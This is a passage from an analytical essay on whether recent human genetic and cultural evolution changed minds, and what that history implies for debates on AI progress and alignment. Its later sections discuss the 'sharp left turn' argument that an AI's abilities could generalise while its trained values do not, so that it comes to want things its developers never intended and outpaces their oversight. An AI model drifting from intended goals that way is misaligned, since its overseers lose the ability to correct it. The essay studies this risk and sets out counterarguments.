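Genes and culture can also reinforce each other, which makes their effects difficult to separate. Hawks points out that in a growing population, one group's descendants can multiply without the other's declining. For example, a village that keeps cattle might have 100 people, ten of whom can digest milk as adults. Several generations later it might have 150, of whom 40 can. Their share has risen from 10 to 27 per cent, but the number of people who cannot digest milk has also risen, from 90 to 110. Dairying made the allele for digesting milk useful, and the allele then helped the village grow. Hawks concludes that selection was both a cause and a result of population growth.

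The same could have happened with mental traits. If farming favoured people who saved enough seed for the next year, and their children inherited a slight tendency to do so, later villages would have had more food and more people. An extra 0.01 percentage points of annual growth would make a population 2.7 times larger after ten thousand years than it would otherwise have been, which would account for 1.4 of the eight doublings before 1800. Nobody has measured such an effect or can rule one out.

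In the better-documented cases, genes affected history through people's bodies. According to Sotala's summary, Cochran and Harpending's examples include European diseases that killed many Native Americans and African diseases that long kept Europeans out of much of Africa. Inherited resistance to disease helped determine who could settle where, but it didn't make anyone better at thinking.

A small genetic change could also have had a large effect by changing the number of exceptional people. Suppose major inventions come only from people with an IQ of at least 160, four SD above the original average. About one person in 31,600 in the original population would reach that level. The table applies the three earlier conversions of the ancient DNA results to a country of six million people, roughly the population of England in 1750.

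| Rise in average IQ | People above the old 160 | Compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 1 |
| 3 points | 430 | 2.3 times |
| 8 points | 1,600 | 8 times |
| 20 points | 23,000 | 120 times |

The calculation assumes that ability follows a bell curve even at four SD, where there are few people to check it against, and that the spread of ability stayed the same. If the spread narrowed by 5 per cent, a rise of 3 points would put no extra people above the line. The calculation also assumes that the alleles affected ability in the past as they do now, and that exceptional people had the chance to use their talents.

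Population growth probably did more than genetic change to increase the number of exceptionally gifted people. Between 10,000 BC and 1800, it would have multiplied their number by 250 even if average ability had not changed. Schooling also lets more of them use their ability. If the share of children who learn to read rises from 5% to 50%, ten times as many gifted children can learn from books. If better food or teaching raises average ability by 3 IQ points, as may have happened in a single decade of the Flynn effect, the number of exceptionally gifted people rises as much as it would from a genetic change of the same size.

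The tail effect is a good reason not to dismiss a small genetic change, but it gives little reason to think that genes were the main cause. A rise of 20 points could have mattered a great deal to invention, but the evidence for a rise of 3 points is stronger. The effect of that smaller rise would be hard to notice beside the growth in population and schooling.

### Did people's wants stay the same?

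Basic emotions seem to have stayed the same in kind. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Anthropologists would hardly think it worth reporting that a newly found tribe told jokes, kept secrets and became sexually jealous. These emotions appear in populations that separated tens of thousands of years ago, so they are probably at least that old.

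The strength of an emotion can change much faster. Sotala cites a Russian scientist who bred foxes for tameness and after forty years had animals that enjoyed human company. Cochran and Harpending think rulers made farmers more submissive in a similar way, by killing those who defied them. A commenter on Sotala's post objected that submissiveness would have been a disadvantage for rulers, who left more descendants than their subjects. About 16 million men in central Asia, for example, are said to descend from Genghis Khan. Selection may therefore have preserved a mixture of aggressive and submissive people.

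What people pursue can also change without their genes changing. Family size is the clearest case. Women in South Korea had about six children each in 1960 and now have fewer than one, a fall far too fast for selection to have caused. How people think can change in this way too. The biologist Deric Bownds argues that modern conditions have produced new kinds of brains even though the genetic instructions have hardly changed. Pinker, in *Life in the Fourth Millennium*, describes education as an attempt to get minds to do things they are badly designed for. Children learn to speak by instinct, but many find reading and writing hard.

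People's basic drives have probably changed little, but what those drives lead them to want has changed enormously. Several arguments about AI depend on this difference.

### From shared brains to artificial minds

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, bases his 2008 post on the argument that a complex mechanism needs many genes, so nearly everyone must have them. Tooby and Cosmides make much the same argument. A commenter replied that a useful gene can still spread, though more slowly, when only a fifth of people have the gene it depends on. The correction is fair, but it hardly affects the argument for mechanisms that need dozens of genes.

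Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a "village idiot". He also warns that we tend to expect human emotions in minds that might not have them, because all the minds we know well share this design. For example, scriptwriters often make a calm robot lose its temper under stress. His warning would still be sound if selection had made some populations slightly more patient than others, because it depends only on people sharing the same complex mental machinery.

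Another commenter took the shared design as a reason to expect fast AI progress. If Einstein and the village idiot are so alike, an AI might spend very little time between their levels. But by the same reasoning, if a slight biological difference separates the two, a slight genetic change in a whole population could also matter a lot. Anyone who makes the commenter's argument therefore cannot dismiss recent evolution just because the genetic changes were small. They need evidence about its effects, such as the independent origins of farming or the speed of industrial catch-up.

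In a post responding to the belief in psychological unity, Sotala argues that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Border collies learn a new command after about five repetitions and basset hounds after 80 to 100, though most dog breeds are no more than a few centuries old. This difference is good evidence that selection can change minds quickly, but breeders choose the parents of every litter, and nobody bred farmers that way.

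A commenter on the post questioned Yudkowsky's expectation that people's values would converge, suggesting that people with mild autism tend to reason about morality differently from others. If developers want an AI to follow values that all humans share, differences in what people want matter more than differences in ability. That goal depends on people still wanting largely the same things, which is harder to establish than a shared brain design.

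### Would new abilities bring new goals?

The AI researcher Nate Soares used human history to support his prediction of a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields but its training to behave well will not. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes his point that people's general abilities were enough to reach the moon, without evolution first spending many generations selecting for better rocket engineers. But evolution had also shaped people to leave descendants, and when they became able to reason about that, they invented condoms.

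Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of how people train AI, and offers a story instead. In it, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She cannot make them want that directly, so she gives them drives that lead to it, such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. These drives work well in ancient Africa. She leaves the humans alone and returns in 2025 to find them drinking Coca-Cola, taking drugs to suppress their appetites and exploring imaginary worlds in video games.

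In Byrnes's account, people transformed their world by having ideas, judging which made sense and building on those. Each discovery gave them options that Ev had not foreseen, and their drives led them to choose things she had never intended. Byrnes expects that if an AI could learn in this open-ended way, what it came to want would similarly surprise its programmers.

For his analogy, Byrnes assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for much evolution. That is wrong for real humans, because even mild selection can shift a trait by a standard deviation in 100 generations. Cochran and Harpending also think that a genetic change about 40,000 years ago, possibly from interbreeding with Neanderthals, made people far more inventive. Reich doubts that any single gene was responsible, because his team found no mutation that spread to all humans in the last 400,000 years or so. But he accepts that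 many small changes could have added up.

The argument doesn't depend on the assumption, though. Byrnes could start in 1800 and reach the same conclusion, because most of the examples, including video games, appetite drugs and hormonal contraception, come from the last hundred years, when genetic change was far too small to explain new abilities or tastes.

Others find the same history reassuring. Sotala points out that people still enjoy sweet food and sex, so the drives still work. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, in Byrnes's summary, add that humans have not died out and that most still want children. Byrnes replies that this depends on what one imagines Ev wanted, and that Ev would be surprised either way. People can also watch an AI much more closely than Ev watched humans. Byrnes agrees that this is an important difference but doubts that people could keep up with an AI that was constantly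 discovering new things.

### Would AI progress be fast?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. An animal's brain learns constantly, but almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and evolution then makes only a tiny change to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain goes through billions of steps of learning for each step that evolution takes. When humans began to pass on what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate, and their abilities rose sharply. Developers don't erase everything an AI has learned and start again after each small improvement, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

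This explanation requires culture to have produced most of the gains, with genetic change too small to explain them. The evidence since farming began supports that. It is less clear that Pope is right about how the process started. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that Pope's post is misleading about evolutionary history. Many animals learn from their parents, but none of them has built a civilisation, so passing on knowledge cannot be sufficient. Byrnes adds that Pope overlooks the ability to judge ideas and keep building on the good ones, and an AI that gained this ability could still improve very quickly.

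*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also credits human progress to technology and large-scale social organisation, but expects AI to change the economy over decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Velikov summarises the paper's view as being that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. This argument also requires only that genetic change was too small to explain the gains.

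History shows that knowledge, tools and organisation can greatly increase what minds can do without improving the minds themselves. But we can't infer from this history how fast AI will progress. Culture changed slowly for most of the last ten thousand years partly because people had to be born, taught and persuaded. An AI can copy what it has learned in moments, though it may still have to wait for experiments, factories and laws.

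Patel's argument about AI doesn't assume fixed minds. Selection seems to have acted more strongly on immunity than on intelligence, so he asked Reich whether there was "more room at the top" for intelligence. Developers can train an AI for intelligence without having to give it an immune system. Reich agreed that selection could push intelligence, height and many other traits much further than it has. But he thought this would probably have serious drawbacks, because pushing one trait to an extreme usually means sacrificing others.

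Those trade-offs support Patel's case if they are specific to bodies. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and neither problem limits a computer. But selection on intelligence may also have been weak because being cleverer brought ancient people little benefit. In that case, the weak selection isn't evidence of how useful greater intelligence would be to an AI. And even if human brains are far from the limit, that doesn't show how hard it is to build something better.
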